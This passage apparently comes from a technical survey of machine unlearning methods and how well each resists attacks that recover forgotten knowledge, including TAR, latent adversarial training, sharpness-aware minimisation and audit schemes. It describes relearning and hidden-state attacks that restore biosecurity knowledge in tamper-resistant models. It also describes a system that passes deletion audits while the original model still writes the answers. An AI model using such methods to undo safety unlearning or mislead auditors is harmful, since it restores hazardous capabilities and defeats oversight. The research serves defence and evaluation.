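With the small adapter and 20 examples, calibrated models did better in all 97 comparisons across seeds, forget-set sizes, model sizes, a second benchmark and a second model family. Even with 100 examples, the overlap never exceeded 0.33. Another attacker, who knew about the defence and trained directly to raise the margin, recovered no more than the ordinary attacker (0.15 against 0.18). This is much better than the result with the J-Access penalty, where training on the diagnostic raised recovery.

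The margin target's contribution is less clear. For developers without a retrained reference, Yin and colleagues tested a variant that uses the original model's margins as the target. An unlearned model starts below those margins, so the new forget loss is almost inactive and most of the optimisation pressure comes from the original unlearning loss. A second term keeps margins high on the retain set. This variant still reduced the average overlap to 0.20. Comparable robustness is therefore possible with the margin-based forget loss nearly inactive, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original losses had already settled.

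The main drawback is that average model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11, measured with the same evaluator before and after. Another is that membership scores overshot, ending closer to chance for only six of the 14 methods. Under the same evaluator, two calibrated models passed TOFU's forget-quality test, while none of the uncalibrated models did.

### Whether damage explains the robustness

Low recovery can also indicate general damage, which word overlap does not distinguish from missing knowledge. Yuan and colleagues' reference model had never seen the answers, but it reached an overlap of 0.41 by imitating their style. The calibrated models scored 0.18 after an attacker fine-tuned them on 20 answers in that style. The two studies used different models, but a score this low suggests that many calibrated models no longer wrote normal answers.

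The 8-billion-parameter SimNPO model is an extreme case. After calibration and attack, its overlap was 0.000, but a working model that had not been trained on text about the authors would still get at least some common words right. Calibration lowered the SimNPO model's accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, only from 0.667 to 0.650, but MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can do well on it without being able to write a sentence.

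Other results suggest that damage is not the whole explanation. In one published example, a calibrated gradient-difference model answered a question about an author's name with a string of question marks. After the attack it wrote fluent English again but said that the name was not provided, while the uncalibrated model gave the correct name after the same attack. Utility and recovery are also only weakly correlated across the 14 calibrated models, with a rank correlation of about 0.28 based on the published figures. In the shortened runs that left gradient difference with zero utility, the overlap after the attack still varied from 0.03 to 0.27. The stronger penalty on changes to general answers, which had helped gradient difference, also improved utility and robustness for CRNPO.

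Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage by multiplying each token's margin loss by $1 - p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$. This removes the loss on tokens that the reference model predicts anyway, such as ordinary words. For NPO, utility rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and the overlap after relearning rose from 0.25 to 0.28, so the weighting avoided some of the damage but made unlearning slightly less robust. For SimNPO, it made both results worse, and for gradient difference it lowered the overlap but reduced utility further.

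The paper's limit on how far an attack can raise the margin does not explain why recovery stayed low. When Yin and colleagues measured three attacks, the margin rose by 102 nats for gradient difference and by 7 for NPO. The gaps to the reference before the attack were −91 and −4 nats, so both models probably ended above it, yet the overlap stayed low. The measured rise comes from only 40 examples.

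The paper's tables give no result for the retrained reference under the same attack, a control that could help to settle the question. If the reference also scored far above the calibrated models, missing facts alone could not explain the calibrated models' low scores. Applying margin calibration to the reference itself would be a more direct test. That model contains none of the forgotten facts, so any fall in its overlap after the attack would have to come from damage.

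### Penalising recognition of slightly changed examples

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, train on a different output signal. They found that, after unlearning, image classifiers could still recognise slightly altered versions of forgotten images that a retrained model misclassified. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this happened for over 7 per cent of the forget set when the changes were too small to notice.

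For an image $x$ with label $y$, they measure

$$r(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{unlearned model labels } x' \text{ as } y)}{P(\text{retrained model labels } x' \text{ as } y)},$$

where $x'$ is a random image within a small distance of $x$. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 is a sign of residual knowledge that testing only the original image could miss.

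Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement is unavoidable even for methods with a formal certificate, but the result is limited. It assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability of disagreement it guarantees can be tiny. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the guaranteed probability is at most about 3 in 100,000.

Their remedy, RURK, trains normally on the retain set and raises the loss on altered forget-set images:

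$$L_{\text{RURK}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_R}[\ell(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\ell(x',y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. The altered images can come from a search for versions that the model still recognises or, with less computation, from random changes. Without the alterations, this is gradient difference, which the paper tests under the name NegGrad+. The table gives results for the two methods on CIFAR-10. Relearning time is the number of epochs of fine-tuning until the loss on the forget set is within 5 per cent of the original model's.

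| Model | Errors on the forget set | Membership attack fails | Relearning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 9.5% | 22.5% | 17.3 epochs |
| Gradient difference (NegGrad+) | 14.0% | 18.2% | 1 epoch |
| RURK | 14.6% | 18.2% | More than 30 epochs |

RURK and gradient difference score almost identically on the output tests but differ greatly in how fast they relearn the images, which is encouraging for training on neighbouring examples as well as the originals. However, RURK takes longer to relearn the images than the roughly 17 epochs a model that never saw them should need. It also makes more errors on them than the retrained model does. Both results suggest over-suppression, which is possible because the formula does not include the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues would like the ratio to equal 1, but without a retrained model they can only lower the numerator.

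The advantage in relearning also disappeared on a smaller dataset, where the RURK model relearned in 2.0 epochs and the retrained model in 3.3. The test fine-tunes the model on the same images it then measures, so it shows how fast the model relearns the forget set as a whole, not whether relearning some images helps it recover others.

### Measuring the effect of a loss through its gradients

Before choosing a loss, a developer can estimate what its next training step would do. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the gradient effect for this purpose. Let $L$ be the unlearning loss and $R$ the model's ordinary prediction loss on some dataset $D$. The gradient effect is the dot product of their gradients,

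$$G = \nabla_\theta R(D)\cdot\nabla_\theta L.$$

A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, so the prediction loss on $D$ changes by about $-\eta G$, where $G$ is the gradient effect. The developer wants $G$ to be clearly negative on the forget set, so that the loss rises, and zero or positive on the retain set. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.01 and $G$ is −5 on the forget set and −1 on the retain set, one step raises the losses by about 0.05 and 0.01. The dot product that HAMU monitors during unlearning compares the same kinds of gradients, but the gradient effect works for any loss and can also be calculated for single examples or layers.

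The measure helps explain the damage gradient ascent does. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and dividing by $p$ amplifies the updates for tokens that are already unlikely. Weighted gradient ascent counteracts this by multiplying each token's loss by $p^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the factor $p$ cancels the division, so the update shrinks as the token's probability approaches zero.

Here the signal influences the design of the loss, but training never minimises the signal itself, so it is under less optimisation pressure than if it were used as a penalty. However, $R$ measures only output probabilities, so a loss that suppresses an answer can have the same gradient effect as one that removes the fact. The estimate also holds only for small steps and doesn't measure how easily the model would relearn the facts.

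### Setting the push for each token or example

Weighted gradient ascent pushes hardest on the tokens that the model still predicts well. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal saturation and separates it from importance, which means concentrating on the tokens that matter most for forgetting. Its method, SatImp, combines both in one weight for each token:

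$$w = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}.$$

The first factor is small when the model has nearly stopped predicting the token. The second is small when the model gives the token a probability near 1, as it often does for predictable words that carry little information. With both exponents set to 1, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one at 0.99 gets 0.01 and one at 0.001 gets 0.001.

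*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared both methods with related unweighted methods. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 10 per cent task. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column measures how well the model's answers hide which data someone asked to delete.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Resistance to leakage |
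|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SatImp | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The weighted methods had far better retention in this test but also much more leakage. The unweighted methods' leakage scores may be partly misleading, because the forget set does not stand out when a model answers everything badly. On MUSE-News, gradient difference retained almost as much as the weighted methods (0.69 against 0.71), so their retention advantage on TOFU may not carry over to other data.

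The weights act like a stopping rule for each token, but they only slow the push towards a probability of zero and do not stop it at the retrained reference's level. By Yin and colleagues' definition, a loss with a factor of $p^{\beta_1}$ fades at low probabilities. Their theory therefore suggests that, when combined with a retain loss, both methods would also settle at probabilities above the reference's, where the facts are easier to recover. They did not test either method.

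GSUO, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, instead gives every example a target distribution. It is a method for image classifiers and sorts the forget set by how confident the original model was. For an image in the confident group, the target mixes the original prediction with a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes:

$$p_{\text{target}} = \alpha\,p_0(x) + \frac{1-\alpha}{C}.$$

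With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, a confidence of 0.98 becomes a target of 0.54. Images with low confidence lie near the boundary between two classes, and a retrained model might well misclassify them, so the target for each is the typical prediction for the most similar other class. GSUO trains the model to match the targets and then fine-tunes it on the retain set.

On CIFAR-10, GSUO's accuracy was 82.3 per cent on the forget set and 82.1 per cent on test images. A retrained model scored 81.2 and 80.6 per cent, while SCRUB's forget-set accuracy was still 89.5 per cent. Results on CIFAR-100 were less convincing. With one network, GSUO reduced retain-set accuracy from 99.5 to 87.0 per cent.

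Matching the average accuracy also does not mean the model treats each image as a retrained one would. Mixing in a uniform distribution does not change which class is most likely, so if training met every target exactly, only the low-confidence images would change class. The developer could then reach almost any average accuracy by moving the threshold between the two groups. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of memorisation. The original model may assign high confidence to a clear photograph of an aeroplane because it is easy to recognise, and a model trained without the photograph would do the same. Lowering the confidence to 0.54 would then be too large a reduction.

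A strong membership attack did find differences between individual images, with an AUROC of 0.749 against GSUO. That was the lowest of the methods compared, but still far from the 0.5 of random guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GSUO protects privacy less well than retraining and that they have not tested it on language models. It is also unclear which signal should set the targets for language models, because Song and colleagues found that none of the scores they measured before an attack reliably predicted which individual facts would return.

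To remove a whole class of images, GSUO uses a signal based on how models retrained without that class behave. In these models, the hidden features of the missing class are more scattered and lie closer to the centre of the other classes, and GSUO has one loss for each change. On a set of face images, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero even without one of the two losses, but using both preserved the remaining classes better. This suggests that a signal taken from retrained models can limit damage to the remaining classes even when a test of forgetting shows no difference.

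### Audit signals added by training

Tiwary and colleagues train on a diagnostic deliberately, to give a provider evidence that it acted on a deletion request. Their audit score compares the original and unlearned models over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$A(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_0(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)\right].$$

A model passes the audit if this score separates the forget set from the retain set. Some methods separate them poorly. For example, gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.62, presumably because it also lowered the probability of retain-set answers.

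For such cases they add GapWiden, a further round of training whose loss on the forget set is

$$L_{\text{audit}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\max(0,\ 6 - A(x,y))].$$

A second term keeps the score near zero on the retain set. The AUROC for gradient ascent rose to 1.00, which was almost guaranteed because the training loss and the audit use the same score.

The target of 6 nats per token is also several nats larger than the change that retraining would produce. Yang and Yeung report that the retrained reference has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on TOFU's forget set, and the original model's loss is close to zero. The training therefore deliberately over-suppresses the deleted data, and outsiders can detect this. For gradient ascent, an attacker's advantage in recognising deleted data, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

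To hide this trace, Tiwary and colleagues change how the system answers questions. In GapVeil, the original model writes each draft, and the unlearned model is used only to calculate the audit score. If the score is too high, the system rejects the draft, blocks its content words, and has the original model write another. This reduced the attacker's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method tested. Retention on TOFU was high because the answers came from the original model. On MUSE-News, where the forget and retain sets overlap more, the system rejected many legitimate answers, and average retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

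The complete system therefore suppresses the knowledge without removing it, because it needs the original model, with its knowledge intact, to answer every question. Users receive that model's answers, although the audit score describes the unlearned model. Yang and Yeung's router similarly kept an untouched copy of the knowledge behind a filter.

The trained signal can still support a narrower claim, that the provider changed a model using the requested records. Suppose an outside auditor has an authentic copy of the original model, the requested records and a comparable sample of retained records. A large gap on the requested records but not on the retained ones would be strong evidence for this claim. No gap would mean that the model still assigned the requested answers about the same probability as before. Neither result would show whether the information was still in the weights, since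 a model with frozen lower layers could produce the same gap. GapVeil also cannot check whether the provider actually used the audited model and had deleted the original, so the auditor would have to check both another way.

Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights might use the added gap to extract the data a user asked to delete. They therefore assume the provider keeps the weights secret, and say open-weight models would need other safeguards.

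## Putting an attacker inside the training loop

The J-Access penalty used the same lens throughout training, so the model could change in ways the lens did not detect. A developer can instead attack the model at every training step and penalise whatever the attack recovers, so that the attack changes as the model does.

### The two-level objective

Let $R(\theta,a)$ be how much of the forget set an attack $a$ recovers from a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the developer simulates. Training solves

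$$\min_\theta\ \lambda R(\theta,a^*) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} R(\theta,a).$$

Each step has an inner part that searches for a strong attack on the current model and an outer part that changes the model so that this attack recovers less. When both parts use the same measure $R$, this is a min-max problem. Some methods give the attacker a different loss from the developer's.

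The toy model that stored a fact in two hidden coordinates, $h=(1,1)$, shows the advantage. A fixed penalty on the first coordinate ended at $h=(0,1)$, with half of the storage intact. Now suppose a simulated attacker can choose any output weights $w$ of length at most $\rho$. The best choice points along $h$ and recovers

$$\max_{\|w\|\le\rho} w\cdot h = \rho\|h\|.$$

Training can lower this only by shrinking the whole of $h$, so it ends at $(0,0)$ and the fact is gone. But the result depends on which attacks are in $\mathcal{A}$. If the simulated attacker can change only the first output weight, it recovers at most $\rho|h_1|$, and training stops at $(0,1)$ again.

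### Simulating a relearning attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) puts fine-tuning in the inner loop. Its method, TAR, is meant for models whose weights anyone can download and should withstand about 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

TAR starts from a model that has already undergone simpler unlearning, which scrambles the hidden states for forget-set text. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this alone lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5 to 27.3 per cent, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6 per cent on average. To prevent this, TAR adds 750 rounds of adversarial training, each of which goes as follows:

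1. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, run a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, measure how confidently the attacked model predicts a separate batch of forget-set text. The loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.
3. Compute the gradients of that loss at the attacked weights and add them up.
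4. Go back to $\theta$ and update it with those gradients and the gradient of a retain loss.

The last step takes a shortcut. If the attack changes the weights by $\Delta(\theta)$, so that $\theta'=\theta+\Delta(\theta)$, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta') = \left(I+\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L\big|_{\theta'}.$$

The derivative of $\Delta$ describes how different starting weights would have changed the attack. Computing it would require differentiating through all 64 steps, and TAR leaves it out. Even so, the rounds total 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

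The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When the outer loss raised the attacker's prediction error, training produced a model whose error jumped in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. An adaptive objective can therefore also be satisfied without producing lasting resistance. The loss based on even predictions eventually remained effective throughout the simulated attack.

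The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for the other subjects.

| WMDP subject | Original model | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
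| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

This is a large gain over RMU, which lost most of its effect. The gain came with an average loss of about 10.6 points in other knowledge. A lighter penalty for biology kept other knowledge at 62.5 per cent and still held accuracy after attack to 39.9 per cent, so much of the protection is possible with less damage.

The protection doesn't look like removal, though. During one attack of 1,000 steps, the model's loss on biosecurity text never fell below 7 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 1,100. A model that had never been trained on the subject would predict the ordinary English words in such text far better than that, and would learn some biology from the fine-tuning. TAR seems to obstruct learning in this area, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that when accuracy on the forgotten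 subject stays low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects is low too, which leaves the attacker with a broken model. A developer who publishes the weights may want exactly that, but the retrained reference would not behave this way. Harmless fine-tuning on economics texts still worked, raising accuracy on economics questions from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent while biology rose only from 28.1 to 30.1.

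### Attacks on hidden states

Fine-tuning a model inside every training step takes a lot of computation. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, leave the weights alone in the inner loop and disturb the hidden states instead. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers below the disturbance and $g_\theta$ the layers above it. The attacker looks for the small change to the hidden state that best brings out the forgotten text $\tilde y$:

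$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

The attack takes repeated gradient steps and scales $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. The developer then applies the unlearning loss with $\delta^*$ in place, which trains the model to fail even with this help. Sheshadri and colleagues usually disturbed four layers at once. When they combined the method with RMU, they disturbed the hidden states just before the layer RMU acts on.

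This imitates an evaluator who manipulates hidden states to bring out an answer, as in activation patching. A relearning attack therefore tests something the training did not simulate. Sheshadri and colleagues used a very small relearning attack, training the model up to 20 times on the same two forget-set examples and keeping the best score. As with the five-example attack on RMU, most of the knowledge that came back was probably still in the model before the attack.

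With gradient ascent on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology questions was 37.4 per cent after ordinary unlearning and 63.0 per cent after the attack, slightly above the original 62.5. With latent adversarial training added, accuracy was 26.9 per cent before the attack and 55.4 per cent after it. This was a slightly larger gain, but from a lower start, and the final accuracy was still lower. Over both unlearning methods and both subjects (biology and cybersecurity), the attack closed 74.7 per cent of the gap to the original model without adversarial training and 59.9 per cent with it. The evidence for RMU is weaker, because adversarial training reduced its biology accuracy after the attack from 50.3 to 43.0 per cent, but the standard errors over three seeds were 5.8 and 7.4 points.

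The method did better on a test closer to its own inner attack. After unlearning the Harry Potter books, a model given a plot summary in its prompt scored 0.116 for familiarity without the adversarial training and 0.039 with it. The general knowledge score (MMLU) fell from 0.456 to 0.439.

Each of these runs fitted on a single GPU and took less than 12 hours. In a related experiment on refusals, training with such attacks needed about nine times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues also found training with attacks hard to configure, because the result depended on the dataset, the layers and the limit $\epsilon$.

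### Small changes to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, simulate relearning much more cheaply, as one small worst-case step in the weights. If $L_f$ is the forget loss and $L_r$ the retain loss, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta).$$

For a small $\rho$, the loss is nearly linear, so the worst step points along the gradient and there is no need to search for it:

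$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_f}{\|\nabla L_f\|}, \qquad L_f(\theta+\delta^*) \approx L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L_f(\theta)\|.$$

In a training step, the developer computes the gradient of the forget loss, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along it, computes the gradient again there, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. This takes roughly one extra forward and backward pass on the forget set. It is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) because it penalises places where the loss rises steeply nearby. With $\rho=0.01$ and a forget loss of 0.20, the worst-case loss is 0.25 if the gradient has length 5 and 0.21 if it has length 1.

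Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO on Zephyr and compared it with four other ways of smoothing the loss. One averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights, and another averages the weights of successive checkpoints. The other two add a penalty to the forget loss, either on the length of its gradient or on its curvature, which is how fast that gradient changes nearby. The table gives per cent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where lower is better, except in the MMLU column, which gives MMLU accuracy, where higher is better.

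| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random changes | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with averaged weights | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |
| NPO with a gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |

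SAM helped most against an attacker who had few examples and went over them repeatedly. Against 60 examples, the model trained with SAM still lost most of its protection. Averaging the weights doesn't simulate an attack, yet it did almost as well as SAM against 20 examples, so part of SAM's gain may come from smoothing in general.

The simulated attacker also has an unusual goal, which is to raise the forget loss. A real attacker would normally fine-tune on the ordinary prediction loss. With NPO, flattening the forget loss may not flatten the ordinary loss. The gradient of the NPO loss contains the factor $W$, which shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely, so training could flatten the NPO loss just by suppressing the answer further. The gradient of the ordinary loss has no such factor. This effect can't fully explain SAM's benefit, because NPO with SAM also recovered less than plain NPO when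 the attacker fine-tuned on news articles, school mathematics problems or film reviews, which involve no forget loss. Fan and colleagues also plotted the ordinary loss and found it flatter, but they plotted it along random directions, whereas an attacker follows the gradient.

Combining SAM with RMU gave weaker protection than combining it with NPO. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7, while an attacker can change every layer. The results are also sensitive to $\rho$, which gave little protection at 0.001 and interfered with unlearning at 0.1. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same technique to hallucinations in models that take images.

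### A membership attacker in the loop

Membership inference can play the attacker too. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and knows that the other will respond as well as possible. The unlearner releases a model. The auditor collects the model's outputs on forget-set images and on unseen test images, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The unlearner therefore minimises

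$$L(D_R;\theta) + \alpha\,M(\theta, a^*(\theta)),$$

where $M$ is the classifier's success and $a^*$ the parameters of the best classifier for this model.

Refitting the auditor makes it harder to fool. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 on the forget set and 0.5 on test images, and the auditor labels everything below 0.3 a member. Raising the forget-set loss to 0.35 would fool a fixed auditor, but refitting would move the threshold to about 0.43 and catch the change. Raising the loss to 0.9 would also fail, because the refitted auditor would then label high-loss images as members. The unlearner does best when the two sets of losses overlap, so the game penalises over-suppression without needing a retrained reference.

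To train against the refitted classifier, Di and colleagues need to know how it would change if the model's outputs $s$ changed. They use a linear support vector machine, whose best parameters satisfy a known set of equations $F(s,a^*)=0$. Since these must still hold after a small change in $s$,

$$\frac{da^*}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}.$$

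(The paper prints the two derivatives in reverse order, which should not matter because existing software does this calculation.) The chain rule then carries the gradient from the classifier back to the model's weights. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the size of the auditor's problem.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth of the training images as the forget set. All figures except the times are percentages. Random guessing would give the attack an accuracy of 50%.

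| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test images | Attack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 92.3 | 92.9 | 50.7 | 14.9 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 93.5 | 89.4 | 52.0 | 1.5 |
| Training on random labels | 98.1 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 93.0 | 55.0 | 0.2 |

The adversarial method came closest to the retrained model on forget-set accuracy, but lost 3.5 points on test images. Its advantage over random labels is tiny on attack accuracy and somewhat clearer on AUROC (0.513 against 0.530). Di and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight given to the simulated auditor, from 0.05 to 5 and found no consistent trend towards the retrained model across all the measures. If the auditor were responsible for most of the improvement, its weight would probably matter more.

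When a whole class was removed, the attack recognised that class with 99.4 per cent accuracy even in the retrained reference, because those images differ from the remaining test images whether or not the model trained on them. Pushing the attack's accuracy towards the 50 per cent target would therefore move the model away from the reference.

The auditor in this game is also narrow, since it is a linear classifier that sees only the unlearned model's outputs. The membership game in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) allows any attack that exploits differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) goes beyond the forget set and has the attacker sort examples into three groups, using membership in both the original model and the unlearned one. An example that looks like a member of the original model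 but not of the unlearned one was probably deleted. Successful training against Di and colleagues' auditor would produce this pattern, as would perfect retraining.

*Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) includes an attacker that compares the original and unlearned models, and adjusts the unlearned model until the attacker does no better than guessing. This can conflict with unlearning, because the easiest way to hide a change in the model's outputs is to leave them unchanged.

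### Re-tests with other attacks

Most of the gains above come from tests that the methods' own developers designed. Yin and colleagues ran seven hardened variants of NPO through the same 20-example adapter attack on TOFU that they used to test margin calibration. After the attack, the variants' answers had an average word overlap of 0.41 with the forgotten answers, compared with 0.35 for plain NPO. The variants' separate results point to a different conclusion from these averages, which suggest that hardening made things worse. The forget score below is the average of four output measures before the attack, and a lower score means more was forgotten.

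| Variant | What it adds to NPO | Forget score | Model utility | Overlap after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO | Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| LATNPO | Worst-case changes to hidden states | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| ILUNPO | An invariance penalty | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SWANPO | Averaged weights | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| RNANPO | Random noise in hidden states | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SAMNPO | Worst-case changes to the weights | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
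| RSNPO | Random changes to the weights | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CRNPO | A curvature penalty | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The last three had forgotten much less than plain NPO before the attack, so their high overlap does not show that hardening failed against relearning. A badly chosen setting could explain the overlap, given how sensitive SAM is to $\rho$. The other four were level with plain NPO before the attack, so the comparison is fair for them. It shows no benefit from hardening, because they also ended level with plain NPO, at 0.34 to 0.37.

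Only two of the seven methods, LATNPO and SAMNPO, search for a worst-case attack, so their combined average of 0.41 does not measure how well adversarial training works in general. The panel also has no version of TAR. It differs from the original tests in almost every respect, with a 1-billion-parameter model, invented authors and written answers instead of multiple choice. These differences make it useful, because a developer cannot choose the conditions under which someone else attacks the model. Yin and colleagues attribute the result to NPO's fading push to forget, which the added terms do not correct. Margin calibration lowered the average for the seven methods to 0.21, with the same loss of utility that it caused elsewhere.

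TAR's developers ran the most informative test of the method. They used a two-stage attack that fine-tunes the model first on retain-set text and then on biosecurity text. When TAR was trained without simulating this attack, the attack raised biology accuracy to 58.7 per cent. When training included a 64-step version, accuracy after the full 500-step attack was only 29.7 per cent. The version trained without the simulation still gave useful protection, averaging 44.9 per cent accuracy over all 26 attacks, against 64.9 for RMU. TAR's protection also carried over from 64 simulated steps to 500 real ones, and simulating longer attacks extended it further. It was less reliable against adapters and some learning rates outside the range used in training.

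The protection also depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when Qi and colleagues re-tested it with the data shuffled differently, it held at 1,000 steps in some runs but not in others. Part of the cause was a software fault that had made the original test attacks reuse data orders from training. With the fault fixed, the protection held for 500 steps, but beyond that it varied widely between repeats.

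An attacker in the loop therefore answers the Goodhart objection only for attacks similar to those it simulates. It improves on a fixed readout for these attacks because it adapts each time training hides the knowledge in a new place, and the protection can extend well beyond the exact attacks used in training. The knowledge may still be as easy to recover as before with other kinds of attack, as the two-stage attack showed. Training can also exploit an inner attacker that is too weak to find the best attack available to it, for instance by blocking the first few steps of fine-tuning.

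A developer who uses this kind of training needs a final check with a different type of attack, not just new data for the same attack. One candidate would be fine-tuning on text that shares only sentence structure with the forget set. The developer also has to avoid using this check to improve the method. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR, and then improved TAR against them. This made TAR stronger, but it also means that the average over the 26 attacks partly reflects attacks they had optimised against.
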